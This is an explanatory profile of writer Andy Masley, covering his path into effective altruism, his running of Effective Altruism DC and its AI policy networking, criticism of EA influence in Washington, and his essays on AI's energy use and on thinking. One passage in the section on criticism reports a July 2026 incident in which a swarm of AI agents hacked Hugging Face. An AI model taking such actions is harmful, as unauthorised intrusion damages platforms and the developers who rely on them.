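# Andy Masley on effective altruism and AI risk, and the work of Effective Altruism DC

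## Effective altruism and Masley's route into it

Andy Masley is a full-time writer in Washington, DC, who covers AI, public policy and other subjects. He previously ran the city's effective altruism group for about four years. Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and a movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The local group, Effective Altruism DC (EA DC), is a nonprofit for people in the Washington area who want to apply those ideas to their careers and donations.

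By his own account, Masley grew up in Webster, Massachusetts, majored in philosophy and physics at Clark University in Worcester, and taught high school physics for seven years. *What is effective altruism?*, an undated essay on his website, traces his interest in effective altruism (EA) to a video he saw in 2009, in which the philosopher Peter Singer discussed the ethics of spending money and giving to charity. The movement's founders named it in 2011 while setting up an umbrella organization for two Oxford groups, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *About CEA*. Masley came across EA itself in 2013, as a college student reading *Reasons and Persons* by the philosopher Derek Parfit. People in EA then talked mostly about earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Masley didn't see himself doing that, so he followed EA from a distance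 and donated where he could.

Volunteers organized a DC group in 2015, but Masley remembers the local scene as quiet until around 2020, when an organizer brought a lot of people together. He started attending events, then volunteered to run them, then took a paid job as director, first part-time and later full-time. According to EA DC, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which funds similar groups in other cities, funded those jobs, paying for a part-time organizer in 2021 and full-time organizers in 2022.

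His departure date is less clear. EA DC's website still listed him as executive director in October 2025, and a page on his own site still described him as running the group in mid-November. By April 2026 he was describing the job as past. The two web pages may have been out of date, though, and a four-year tenure starting in 2021 would have ended in 2025, so he may have left somewhat before mid-November. A grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, now supports his writing.

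### What people in EA work on

The philosopher Alice Crary, a critic of effective altruism, describes it in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) as a programme for "rationalising charitable giving" that positions individuals to do the most good per unit of money or time. According to Masley's essay, the movement first looked for the charities that save the most lives per dollar and later came to focus as much on careers.

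People in EA sort their efforts into cause areas, broad problems that they work on or donate to. Masley names three that the movement has settled on: global health and development, animal welfare, and existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People in EA are supposed to start without loyalty to any of these, an attitude that the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours calls cause neutrality. One reason 80,000 Hours recommends it is the size of the differences involved. Its essay *Effective altruism in a nutshell*, which EA DC reposted for newcomers, claims that some ways of improving the world are 1,000% or even 10,000% better than others. If gaps that large exist between problems as well as within them, choosing which problem to work on matters more than working hard on whichever one came along first.

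Advanced AI joined the list because of concern about existential risk. AI systems more capable than people might pursue aims nobody intended, or give whoever controls them power that nobody can later undo. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations, so people who count future lives equally will think even a small reduction in its probability is very valuable. People who give priority to those alive today will value that reduction less, though they still count the deaths of everyone now living. In the reposted essay, 80,000 Hours includes future generations in its reasoning, but acknowledges that sceptics about AI may be right and the effort may be wasted.

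The other attraction was that hardly anyone was working on it. The funder Coefficient Giving recalls in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) that its early money for worst-case risks "felt highly speculative" and that it could not find enough talent to fund. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project by some students that later became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training program for AI safety, the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. The program's first cohort had five fellows.

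How much AI dominates the movement depends on the measure. Masley wrote that AI was the main issue for the most active members, but that the community as a whole spent far more money on global health, and that only 14% of active members put AI first in a 2020 survey. That survey is now old, but Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, makes a similar complaint that a movement with a long record in bednets and vaccines has become known for saying AI will kill everyone, which many of its members don't believe.

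### The ITN framework

Cause prioritization means comparing problems to decide where extra money or work would do the most good. The usual method is the ITN framework, which means judging a problem by its importance, its tractability (how far extra work helps) and its neglectedness (how little people are already doing about it). The reposted essay has an informal example that covers all three criteria. Someone who donates to a cancer research charity every year considers whether there are other diseases that place as large a burden on health, that funders haven't already saturated, and that researchers might cure more easily.

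80,000 Hours has also written the framework as arithmetic, with three ratios that multiply together:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra unit of resources}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}} \times \frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ increase in resources}} \times \frac{\%\text{ increase in resources}}{\text{extra unit of resources}}$$

The first term after the equals sign, importance, is how much better the world gets when one percent of the problem is solved. The second, tractability, is the percentage of the problem solved by a one percent increase in resources. The third, neglectedness, is the percentage increase in resources from one more dollar or worker, which is larger when the field is smaller. The intermediate units cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar or worker, which is what a donor wants to know.

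*What is effective altruism?*, an introductory essay on the EA Forum with the same title as Masley's, compares pandemics with terrorism. The United States spends around $8 billion a year on preventing pandemics and has spent around $280 billion a year on counterterrorism. An extra $1 billion would therefore increase pandemic spending by 12.5% and counterterrorism spending by about 0.36%, a 35-fold difference in neglectedness. COVID-19 killed over 21 million people, while terrorists killed roughly 500,000 in 50 years, so pandemics are about 42 times as important if measured by deaths. Together, these figures imply that counterterrorism would have to be nearly 1,500 times as tractable for the extra money to do as much good there. The comparison is crude. It sets American budgets against worldwide deaths, and terrorists may have killed so few people partly because governments spent so much on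 stopping them. Still, it would take a large correction to close the gap.

Nobody can do this calculation for a risk that has never materialized. There have been no AI catastrophes on that scale to count, so people have to estimate the problem's importance by multiplying a probability they have judged by a value for everyone who would lose out. Careful people disagree about both. In his essay, Masley says he probably put a lower probability on AI as an existential risk than a lot of people in EA did, and a much higher one on nuclear war.

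The case for tractability is probably weaker. People who hand out bednets can compare child deaths with and without the nets. For AI, it isn't clear what solving one percent of the problem would look like, so there is nothing to measure the work against. Masley said that GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities, had probably saved around 150,000 lives (Olvera's more recent figure is about 340,000), but he called himself agnostic about what EA had done to prevent catastrophic risks.

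Neglectedness is the easiest to estimate because spending and staffing are recorded, but the estimate depends on whose work counts, such as whether to include an AI company's own safety team, and it changes quickly once funders arrive. Errors in the ratios also multiply, because the ratios are multiplied together. If importance and tractability could each be ten times too high or too low, the product could be a hundred times too high or too low.

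### A worked example: alcohol

Masley best illustrates the framework with alcohol, a problem he takes seriously but would still leave off the list. In *Alcohol is so bad for society that you should probably stop drinking*, Masley (2023) bases his case on the 100,000 to 140,000 Americans who, by his figures, die from alcohol each year, and on the part that everyone else's example plays in their drinking. He thinks the average drinker suffers few if any ill effects. He cites research on households that moved between American states, in which the current environment explained about two-thirds of the differences in how much alcohol people bought.

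One person dies from alcohol each year for every 1,900 who drink. Over 50 years of drinking, from age 20 to 70, that comes to one death for every 38 regular drinkers (1,900 ÷ 50), a figure that caused trouble. Masley pictures each of the 38 casting a vote to keep alcohol normal, and he doesn't want to be one of them.

KatWoods (2025) cross-posted the piece to the forum LessWrong in August 2025, and Masley later joined the discussion under another copy on the EA Forum. He quoted a reader who had asked for the source and thought that "1/38 every year in a lifetime of drinking" misinterpreted the data. Masley accepted this as a mistake, said he would like to correct a few other points, and stood by his broader claims. His current version has new figures for the costs of drunk driving, among other changes, but still includes the 1 in 38 figure.

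Masley may have conceded too much, or at least the wrong thing. The reader misstated the claim, since 1 in 38 was always a lifetime figure. The division is fine, and compounding the annual risk instead of adding it up gives about 1 in 38.5, but the inputs are shakier. If the 1,900 refers to Americans, then 140,000 deaths a year would require about 266 million drinkers, roughly every adult in the country. Masley also switches from "people who drink" to "people who regularly drink", which is a different group. The biggest problem is that the figure is an average over people who drink very different amounts. By his own numbers, the top 10% of drinkers buy 60% of the alcohol, so 1 in 38 is of little use for estimating the risk to someone who has wine on Fridays.

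That imbalance is also a problem for the argument about setting an example. One EA Forum commenter expected that light drinkers giving up alcohol would have only a weak effect on heavy drinking. On LessWrong, Cleo Nardo pointed out that if everyone except alcoholics quit, demand would fall by 40% and alcohol might get cheaper for a while, possibly by enough to cancel the benefit.

Masley rejected the idea that alcohol should be a top cause in EA. In the same comment, he wrote that it "isn't especially tractable or neglected" and that there are much bigger problems. He attributes 5.1% of the global disease burden to alcohol, and the problem persuaded him to change his own life, but many people already work on it and such a popular habit is hard to change.

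How tractable the problem is depends on the approach, however. Persuading drinkers to stop looks hard, but taxes look easier, and Masley's post cites an estimate that raising American alcohol prices by 10% would save 2,000 to 6,000 lives a year. GiveWell has made a grant for alcohol policy work, partly to find out over three years how tractable policy change is, and thought the results might lead it to recommend tens of millions of dollars more. It was quite uncertain whether the work would match its top charities. GiveWell's position is more open than Masley's, though his comment was a quick forum reply that didn't discuss policy.

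### Masley's wider outlook

Masley's argument in the alcohol post rests only partly on calculation. He also writes that because he has no genetic predisposition to alcoholism, he has a special responsibility not to normalize something that ruins less lucky people. This fits his essay on EA, where he presents the movement as broadly consequentialist, meaning that it judges actions by their results, but says he isn't a consequentialist himself and probably identifies more with "some form of Kantian contractualism". Roughly, views of that kind hold that right actions follow principles everyone could accept. He still finds consequentialism useful for the counterintuitive conclusions it turns up.

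Masley is a liberal in the older sense of wanting people with radically different ideas of the good life to live together with as much freedom as possible. He is also a value pluralist who believes there are many good lives to choose from. He wants society to focus far more on extreme suffering, and admits that this is in tension with the other two commitments. He brings up animals constantly, on the grounds that almost all conscious beings are nonhuman animals. In the undated essay, he reported giving away 10% of his income, half to GiveWell's top charities and half to animal welfare groups.

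For Masley, EA is "one philosophical view among many", alongside political liberalism and a naturalism he associates with Peirce, Quine and Dennett. The undated essay introduces EA as a cluster of ideas about doing the most good possible with one's money and career. In *3 thoughts on effective altruist comms*, published in October, Masley (2026) denies that EA is just about "doing the most good", a phrase he now finds philosophically contentious. He wants to promote a set of ideas about ethics, minds, markets and evolution without vouching for the people who hold them. He writes that when he meets another effective altruist, he knows only that they will have a lot to talk about on one very specific topic.

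## Effective Altruism DC under Masley and its part in AI policy careers

CEA's funding turned EA DC from a volunteer group into a small professional operation, which incorporated as a nonprofit in late 2022. By October 2025, EA DC had over 1,000 newsletter subscribers and described itself as one of the most active EA groups in the world. The subscriber count overstates participation, since it includes people who signed up but never attended anything.

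The staff page at that time listed only Masley and Arthur Wright, the head of community. Wright had a master's degree in economics and had been a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. The group named only one funder, CEA. Its board had five members, including Virginia Blanton, director of operations at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The others were Luke Freeman of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity; Jeffrey Poche of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks; Katherine Li of Social Finance; and Lincoln Quirk, the founder of Wave Mobile Money.

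### The playbook for new groups

Naomi Nederlof, who manages CEA's grants to local groups, asked Masley to write down how he ran EA DC so that other organizers could copy it. In his playbook, he gives new organizers two months to set up the basics, starting with the website, which should have one obvious button leading to one simple form. Anyone who fills it in gets an automatic email with a short explanation of EA, a packet of reading and a link to book a call of 15 to 30 minutes. The packet includes an invitation to the group's Slack or Discord, where newcomers introduce themselves.

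Most of the sorting happens during the call, when an organizer or volunteer finds out what the newcomer is interested in, answers questions and suggests activities. They also try to find out what the newcomer thinks EA is. If the answer is roughly "any kind of good work", Masley wants the organizer to push back "politely but firmly". He also tells organizers to watch for people who promote one specific cause and don't seem interested in justifying it by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. Organizers should tell these people early on that other members will regularly challenge their ideas. Ideally, newcomers then join a reading group or an introductory course with an established curriculum.

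After that, the group's job is to make introductions. Masley recommends a directory where members list their skills and career interests, one-on-one meetings between members, and a Slack channel for jobs from the 80,000 Hours job board and from members who know of openings. He wants newcomers to feel that their access to opportunities depends on their professional and intellectual contributions, not on who their friends are. Although the movement started out comparing charities, he puts more weight on careers than on charitable giving events, which he finds repetitive and would hold only once or twice a year.

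Masley's reading list for organizers consists of the EA Handbook, the 80,000 Hours career guide, *Doing Good Better*, and *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. An organizer who reads all four will know the case for worrying about AI, whether or not they agree with it.

### Whether the group was neutral between causes

EA DC told newcomers that they didn't have to agree with any particular idea in EA, including the belief, held by many members, that "advanced AI may pose an existential risk to humanity". The group answered "Not really" when asked whether it took official positions in EA debates, and said it didn't claim to know which cause areas matter most. But Masley's playbook has organizers challenge people whose causes fail the ITN test, and it's hard to see how a group can do that without a view on which causes matter.

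Most of the conflict is resolved if the group's rule was that people could argue for any cause at EA DC events, as long as they were willing to say why it might be among the best uses of money or a career. Masley also tells organizers to explain that causes outside EA aren't useless or bad, but just don't meet what he calls the very narrow criterion of being the most important cause in the world to work on.

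In the model Masley was recommending, the rule about offensive remarks also explicitly protected sceptics about AI risk. Organizers may stop talk that makes members uncomfortable if it has nothing to do with a major EA cause area. But Masley says the group has to let members argue that working on AI safety is a waste of time, or that eating meat is fine because animals aren't conscious, even if some people take offence.

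But some of the conflict remains. Masley suggests that organizers practise on someone playing a member who is "confused about why their cause isn't a main cause area". That wording treats the list of main causes as settled and the member as the one who has something to learn. The test also favours the values of people who are comfortable comparing a neighbourhood food bank with bednets, a comparison some people reject altogether. The group had also settled at least one practical question by serving only vegan food.

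A fair organizer would also have to ask newcomers who were already convinced about AI the same questions, especially the one about tractability. The playbook doesn't exempt them, but its advice on difficult conversations is mostly about people whose causes are not on the list. A newcomer who wanted to work on AI safety would probably have had an easier first call than one who wanted to work on literacy in American schools.

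The group interpreted the list fairly loosely. It held meetups on climate change and on what it called democracy preservation, neither of which is among the three cause areas Masley says the movement has settled on.

### AI meetups and introductions to policy people

AI was one of several subjects on EA DC's calendar. From mid-April to the end of October 2025, the calendar listed five animal welfare meetups, four AI meetups, and three each on global health and international security. The AI group was supposed to meet monthly, but the calendar lists no meetings for it in August or September.

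Most of these events were meals. Effective Altruism DC's *AI cause area meetup* on May 11 was a 90-minute lunch at a vegan Asian restaurant in Franklin Square, open to anyone who wanted to talk about AI safety and governance, meaning the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. The July meeting, in Meridian Hill Park, was more structured. The organizers chose two podcast interviews with Ord for members to discuss, and described his views on the pace of AI progress as more conservative than much of what people in EA had been hearing. Members planned to talk about when AI might automate large numbers of jobs or increase existential risk.

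A larger networking event in April had separate stations for AI and five other causes. The organizers asked attendees to avoid EA buzzwords and to expect both students and people with senior experience.

In January 2025, Masley published a guide for people visiting Washington from out of town. A visitor considering a career in AI policy, for example, can fill in a form with their interests and reasons for the trip. An organizer then offers them a video call before they travel and introduces them to members who work on AI, whom they can meet in person or talk to online beforehand. Visitors can also join the group's Slack and introduce themselves there. The organizers may know a member with a spare room, sometimes free, or a co-working space that rents desks.

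EA DC would also send her to EmergingTechPolicy.org, a website about policy careers in AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and a few related fields. If her dates worked, she could go to an AI meetup. The guide strongly urges her to ask for more contacts after each conversation. Masley writes that one of the biggest mistakes newer people make is to hold back because they worry about taking up members' time, when even 15 minutes with a local expert can be useful. He explains that in Washington, much of what people know about policy sits in small pockets in different parts of the government, so an outsider has to find the right person to ask. He adds that someone once compared EA DC to a network of Canadians in Washington who help other Canadians get ahead.

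Most of the group's more active members worked in policy in some way, whether in Congress, the executive branch, or think tanks and nonprofits trying to influence the government, so a newcomer could meet well-placed people. The group had less to offer those who preferred to do technical research on making AI systems behave as intended. Masley notes in the playbook that not many people in DC do that work, so he relied on contacts in other cities when members asked for introductions.

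None of this is lobbying, which means pressing officials to support or oppose particular laws or decisions. Some members tried to influence the government as part of their jobs, but EA DC's guides and event listings describe introductions, discussions and career advice, and include no bill the group supported or official it petitioned. Introductions can still affect policy. Congressional offices and agencies depend on the people they hire, so a network that helps people who care about AI risk find those jobs will have some effect on what the offices pay attention to.

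### Criticism of EA influence in Washington

Critics have made much the same point about much richer organizations. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the report for Fortune, described this as covert influence by an organization with ties to leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics objected that the fellows belonged to a network that wanted Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks, which might not be the risks most in need of attention, and that the fellows might be sympathetic to the big AI companies.

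The Washington Examiner later made a similar case against the Horizon Institute in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon received $2.9 million in seed funding from Open Philanthropy and another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, a foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz runs with his wife.

These are complaints about a funder and the fellowships it supported. EA DC didn't pay anyone's salary in Congress, and it seems to have spent most of its AI budget on lunches. But EA DC and the funder are still connected, because both helped people who were worried about AI into policy careers, and Open Philanthropy, under its new name, now pays for Masley's writing. Saying that EA DC didn't lobby doesn't fully answer critics who object to the staffing itself. Those critics, however, would need more evidence than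 a fellow's presence in an office to show that the office made a different decision as a result.

In September 2026 the attacks became much louder and much less specific. After several AI leaders called for slower development, the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had described EA-linked groups as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation. The administration mainly argued that this view of AI would put the United States behind China. Trump went further and called the idea of AI taking over a hoax.

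Whether the evidence for existential risk was thin depends partly on the year. Even Coefficient Giving considered its early grants speculative, and in 2023 a sceptical congressional staffer could reasonably have said that the argument was mostly theory. That became harder to say in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI turned for help to two outside organizations, including Redwood Research, which Coefficient helped to start and still funds. The break-in was far from human extinction, but it shows that AI systems can cause serious trouble and that at least some of the speculative grants paid for expertise that a leading company later needed.

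eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report from November, quotes a direct reply to critics from Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA. He thinks EA's ideas are strange enough that people sometimes genuinely misunderstand them. He agreed that AI safety gets the most emphasis at the moment, but said that global health and development had received much more money for many years. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks EA is only about AI, but it does little to address concerns about EA's influence in Washington, where a small amount of money can pay for a lot of staff.

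Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at an EA conference in New York, gave AFP a better answer. Brandes at first found the movement's turn to AI "a little bit off-putting" but now thinks that reaction was totally wrong, and credits the early advocates with getting anyone to take the problem seriously. If that's right, the influence that critics complain about was useful because it came early. As someone attending the conference, though, Brandes may be inclined to favor the movement.

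Concern about AI has also spread well beyond EA. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. They see the attacks on EA partly as a way to discredit that wider anxiety before it leads to legislation. The poll makes it hard to present the worry as something a few funders brought to Washington, though it can't settle how dangerous AI is.

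Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has become too close to AI companies and is too willing to let AI take over from humanity. This criticism applies more directly to EA DC than the administration's does, because Blanton, an Anthropic employee, sat on the group's board while it was introducing people to jobs in AI policy. Anthropic has an interest in what AI policy staff think of it. Nothing suggests that Blanton, whose job was in operations, influenced the meetups or the introductions, and one seat out of five wouldn't have given her control. But a group that wanted to look independent of the industry might have chosen someone else.

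### Evidence of impact

The best endorsement of EA DC under Masley comes from Nederlof, who called it one of the most successful city groups in CEA's program when she introduced the playbook. Her opinion is useful evidence because she could compare the group with many others. But CEA was paying for the group, she had commissioned the playbook, and she doesn't say how she measured success. A few readers of the playbook also praised Masley as an organizer, and one called him phenomenal.

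EA DC said it had helped members "access careers in each major EA cause area", but it didn't say how many people it had helped, which jobs they got, or how many of those jobs were in AI. It also didn't cite an outside evaluation. Most of its active members worked in policy, but this is weak evidence that the group helped them get those jobs, because many people in Washington work in policy and the members may have had their jobs before they joined.

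Even a count of placements would not show how many of those people would have found AI policy jobs without the group. A student who travels to Washington to ask about AI policy is already motivated, and she might have found the same job through a professor or a fellowship. To estimate the group's effect, someone would have to ask members which introductions led to an offer and what they would have done without them, then discount the answers, since people tend to give too much credit to a group that has treated them well. People in EA expect roughly this of a bednet charity. It's reasonable to believe that EA DC made it easier to enter AI policy, because introductions help people find work and the group made a lot of effort to provide them, but no one knows how much easier.

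### The group after Masley

It isn't clear who runs EA DC now. In October 2025, the EA DC listing on the EA Forum still named Masley and Wright as its organizers and offered help with policy careers in any cause area. Wright is the obvious guess for Masley's successor.

There is also little evidence of what the group itself has done on AI in 2026. The city did get a two-day conference, *EAGxDC 2026*, at the Marriott Marquis, which had AI governance, biosecurity and global health on the programme and took applications until mid-April. Local organizers usually choose the content and handle admissions for such conferences, while CEA provides money and support, according to the movement's events page, *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*. EA DC may well have been involved, though the conference listing doesn't name the organizers. 80,000 Hours' *Meet people* still recommends Washington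 as one of the main hubs for people interested in AI safety or EA, especially those interested in US policy.

CEA's grants program for local groups, which paid for Masley's job, is changing too. In the summer of 2026 the EA Infrastructure Fund advertised for a new head, who would also oversee an updated version of the program. If EA DC still relies on those grants, whoever got the job will help decide whether the group keeps its paid organizers.

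## Masley's writing on AI and its risks

Masley began blogging as a sideline while he ran EA DC. His blog, The Weird Turn Pro, is named after a line by Hunter S. Thompson. AI was at first one of many subjects, and on a page still up in November 2025, Masley listed it alongside ten others, including friendship, theology and book reviews. He wanted to write posts that would have helped him in his early twenties, even if they were grandiose.

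AI became the main subject of Masley's writing because of conversations at parties. According to the media outlet Pirate Wires (2025), he noticed in January 2025 that when he mentioned using ChatGPT, people asked if he knew how bad it was for the climate. He tried to work out what they meant, did some rough calculations with Claude's help, and wrote *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*. He says his subscriber count has grown at a roughly steady rate ever since. By April 2026 he was writing full-time, and in August TIME magazine named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI (*Andy Masley*, 2026).

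Masley argues that AI's environmental impact should be kept in proportion. AI has hundreds of millions of users, perhaps billions, and anything that so many people do uses alarming totals of water and electricity. He wants readers to compare those totals with other industries, and their own AI use with other things they do. In *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk (2026), he estimated that it would take 200 to 1,000 chatbot prompts a day to raise one person's carbon emissions by 1%. That should reassure anyone who feels guilty about asking a chatbot a question. The estimate is less informative about AI as a whole because, as he told Mounk, most of AI's energy now goes to longer tasks that AI agents work through on their own.

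In *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*, Masley calls it "completely, conclusively ridiculous" to worry about the impact of personal prompts. He is less sure of his early numbers. In a note at the top of *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, he writes that newer estimates put ChatGPT's energy use at about a tenth of what he had assumed, so the original figure understated his case. He also warns that the post's rough calculations for other services are outdated and unreliable, which is less helpful to his case because his comparisons depend on those numbers too.

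### How Masley ranks questions about AI

Masley says on the blog's about page that broader questions about AI "ultimately matter incredibly more" than its effects on the environment. He told Mounk that he wrote so much about water mainly because smart, thoughtful people he knew were refusing to touch what he expected to be one of the main problems of the 2020s and 2030s. He compared this to boycotting the early internet because it used electricity.

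Mounk raised a second way the water issue can distract people. Some dismiss the idea that AI could take many jobs or threaten humanity as science fiction, because they think it will run out of natural resources first. If Masley is right that AI uses resources on the scale of an ordinary industry, that argument loses its main premise, though this doesn't show that the dangers are likely. A shortage of electricity could still slow AI down, because even an industry of that size can have trouble getting enough power where it wants to build.

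Masley's ranking seems to assume that AI uses about as much water and energy as one would expect of a large industry, and that it will become capable enough to change economies, wars and perhaps humanity's chances of survival. If both are true, the broader questions are more important. But importance is only one part of the ITN framework. A town council can vote on a data center next month, while nobody knows how to measure progress against a catastrophe that hasn't happened. So someone could accept the ranking and still think they would do more good by working on local electricity bills.

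Masley planned to keep spending "a decent amount of time" on the environment that year because he had become a significant voice in that debate, although it would be a smaller part of his output.

### The forecast about the debate

Masley also suspects that as AI becomes more capable, the main debate will move far away from the water that individual data centers consume and toward economics, war, philosophy of mind and the risks from very advanced AI. This forecast was on his about page by April 2026. He gave no date for the shift, so the forecast can't have failed yet, but there has been time for some evidence to come in.

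The best evidence in its favor comes from September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The post had 169 million views, and *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) describes the days of debate, predictions and trolling that followed. Some of the response was more about Coxon than about AI. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that anyone could be so definite "after six weeks on the job", though Coxon claimed three years of research across the two companies.

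Two weeks later, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) wrote in *AI Safety, Explained* that existential risk from AI had "officially gone mainstream". Torres, a critic of AI safety, attributed this to an apparently coordinated publicity effort by adherents of "TESCREAL", a label for a group of futurist movements that includes EA. If Torres is right, one might have expected the argument to die down once the publicity stopped.

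The argument about AI risk was still going in November. The blogger Scott Alexander had challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker had declined, saying such debates are confrontational, and published reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed about debates but called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable. Pinker (2026) returned to the subject on November 23 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long essay on intelligence, consciousness and the difference between AI safety and AI doom, which covers two of the four subjects on Masley's list.

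Outside this circle, people have moved on much less. In July, the introduction to *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast by Bateman and Masley (2026), suggested that data centers may be the most controversial objects in America, with communities around the country seeking moratoria. In December, Mounk still found it "astonishing" how often water was the first thing that "normies" brought up when he talked to them about AI. This is only his impression, and he was introducing a guest known for writing about water, but it fits with the local campaigns.

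Polls don't help much here, because they measure worry. The Americans who told Politico's pollsters that AI might destroy humanity were answering a question they were asked, and the same people may spend their evenings at a town meeting about a nearby data center. So far Masley seems to be right about commentators but at best premature about everyone else. He could fairly reply that residents who blame data centers for their utility bills are already arguing about economics.

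### What he has written about advanced AI

Masley writes about the gravest risks in general terms. He says the subject will matter, recommends *The Precipice* to readers who want to understand existential risk, and has written that people are living through "one of the strangest periods that's happened on Earth". In these statements he doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, a date by which he expects very advanced AI, or a position on how governments should regulate AI companies. The closest he comes is a remark in his undated essay that he probably put the existential risk from AI lower than a lot of people in EA did, and he may have changed his mind since then.

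He has discussed the subject at more length in conversation. The listed topics of the video interview *Chatting With Andy Masley About EA, Animal Welfare* include misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend), AI-driven unemployment and the risk of an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. The list doesn't include his answers.

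His posts on AI in general often criticize arguments he thinks are bad. In *AI can obviously create new knowledge* (2025), he disputes the popular claim that AI can only regurgitate what already exists because it learned by imitating language. He argues that knowledge is justified true belief, and that AI can create new knowledge because it can give someone a justified true belief that nobody has had before. This has some bearing on risk, since people who think AI can only repeat its training data have less reason to expect anything dangerous from it.

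Masley defines new knowledge so broadly that, he says, Google searches can create it in the same way. His opponents can therefore accept his point and still doubt that AI can have original ideas, which is probably their real objection. His conclusion is still right, but he would need a more demanding definition to change their minds.

### The lump of cognition fallacy

In *The lump of cognition fallacy*, Masley argues against the claim that chatbots always make their users think less. Louis Anslow, who runs the Pessimists Archive, coined the term for the mistaken idea that there is a fixed amount of thinking to do. Economists call a similar mistake the "lump of labor fallacy", the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do, so immigrants who take jobs must leave fewer for everyone else. This is wrong because jobs create more jobs, as when a new car factory needs mechanics and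 the mechanics need tools. Masley's main example is a Guardian article about not dating people who use chatbots, in which one person says using ChatGPT "shows such a laziness".

Masley argues that a chatbot would leave its user with less to think about only if there were a limited supply of thoughts. Thinking often leads to more things to think about, so people can hand over some of their thinking and still think as much as before, or more.

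He supports this by pointing to how much thinking people have already handed over. Anyone who watches a film lets other people come up with the story, music and sets, and nobody calls that lazy. After seeing *The Lord of the Rings* as a child, Masley thought about nothing else for days. Keyboards, doors, street addresses and the layout of grocery stores also save people from having to think. If the amount of thinking to do were fixed, people today should think far less than their ancestors did, and he says they clearly don't.

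He also uses the extended mind thesis, the philosophical view that thinking happens partly in objects outside the head, such as a phone that stores a friend's number. This thesis is much more contentious than the rest of the argument, which would work just as well without it.

Masley accepts that some thinking is worth keeping. He says it is bad to hand it over when it:

- builds complex tacit knowledge that the person will need later, as homework does;
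- expresses care and presence, as when a partner asks for help with a problem;
- is a valuable experience in itself, like mulling over a film;
- would be deceptive to fake, as with messages on a dating app;
- concerns something "deathly important to get right", and the person doesn't completely trust whoever would be doing the thinking.

One reader objected in the comments that chatbots threaten thinking more than maps or search engines do because they produce language. The reader argued that people develop their opinions by refining what they write, so someone who has a chatbot do the writing gets only an illusion of understanding. The reader had rewritten the comment a few times for this reason, and asked Masley to write specifically about handing linguistic work to chatbots.

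Masley can hardly reject the premise, since his about page quotes the essayist Paul Graham, who argues that nobody has fully formed ideas about a topic until they have written about it. Masley adds that writing even one essay makes him permanently better at thinking about its subject. He could answer that his first condition already covers this, because writing builds knowledge the writer will need. But Graham also says that ideas can feel complete until someone tries to put them into words. Unlike a student who knowingly skips homework, someone who never tries to write the essay may not realize that they have missed anything, which makes the condition hard to apply in the case where it matters most.

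Masley mostly avoids the problem in his own work. He uses chatbots to find sources, then reads and checks the sources himself. He also has chatbots arrange text the way he wants, and whether readers should worry about that depends on how much arranging the chatbots do.

A more sympathetic commenter pointed out that time and attention are limited even if thoughts aren't, so dull tasks crowd out meaningful ones. This may be a better defense of chatbots than Masley's, but it makes the benefit depend on what people do with the time they save. Someone who lets a chatbot plan the week's meals could spend the extra hour on philosophy or on their phone, and the post has no data on which is more common. Masley has a good answer to the claim that chatbots *always* make their users think less, but he has much less to offer someone who has stopped writing their own essays.

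### The grant and the error bounty

Masley quotes in full the purpose of his Coefficient Giving grant, which supports "one year of writing and communications work" that is publicly available and deals with AI, public policy and other topics. He says he isn't an employee of the funder, his views don't represent the funder's, and the grant doesn't oblige him to write from any specific perspective. He doesn't paywall his posts and would rather readers set up a recurring donation to charity than pay him, so he probably depends on the grant quite heavily.

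The funder has its own interest in the subject. It was paying for AI safety work years before such work was popular, and would presumably be pleased if the public worried less about AI's water use and more about advanced AI, which is roughly how Masley ranks the two. Lazzaro, summarizing Politico's 2023 report, also described the funder as having ties to leading AI companies, which benefit when a popular writer tells people it's fine to use chatbots.

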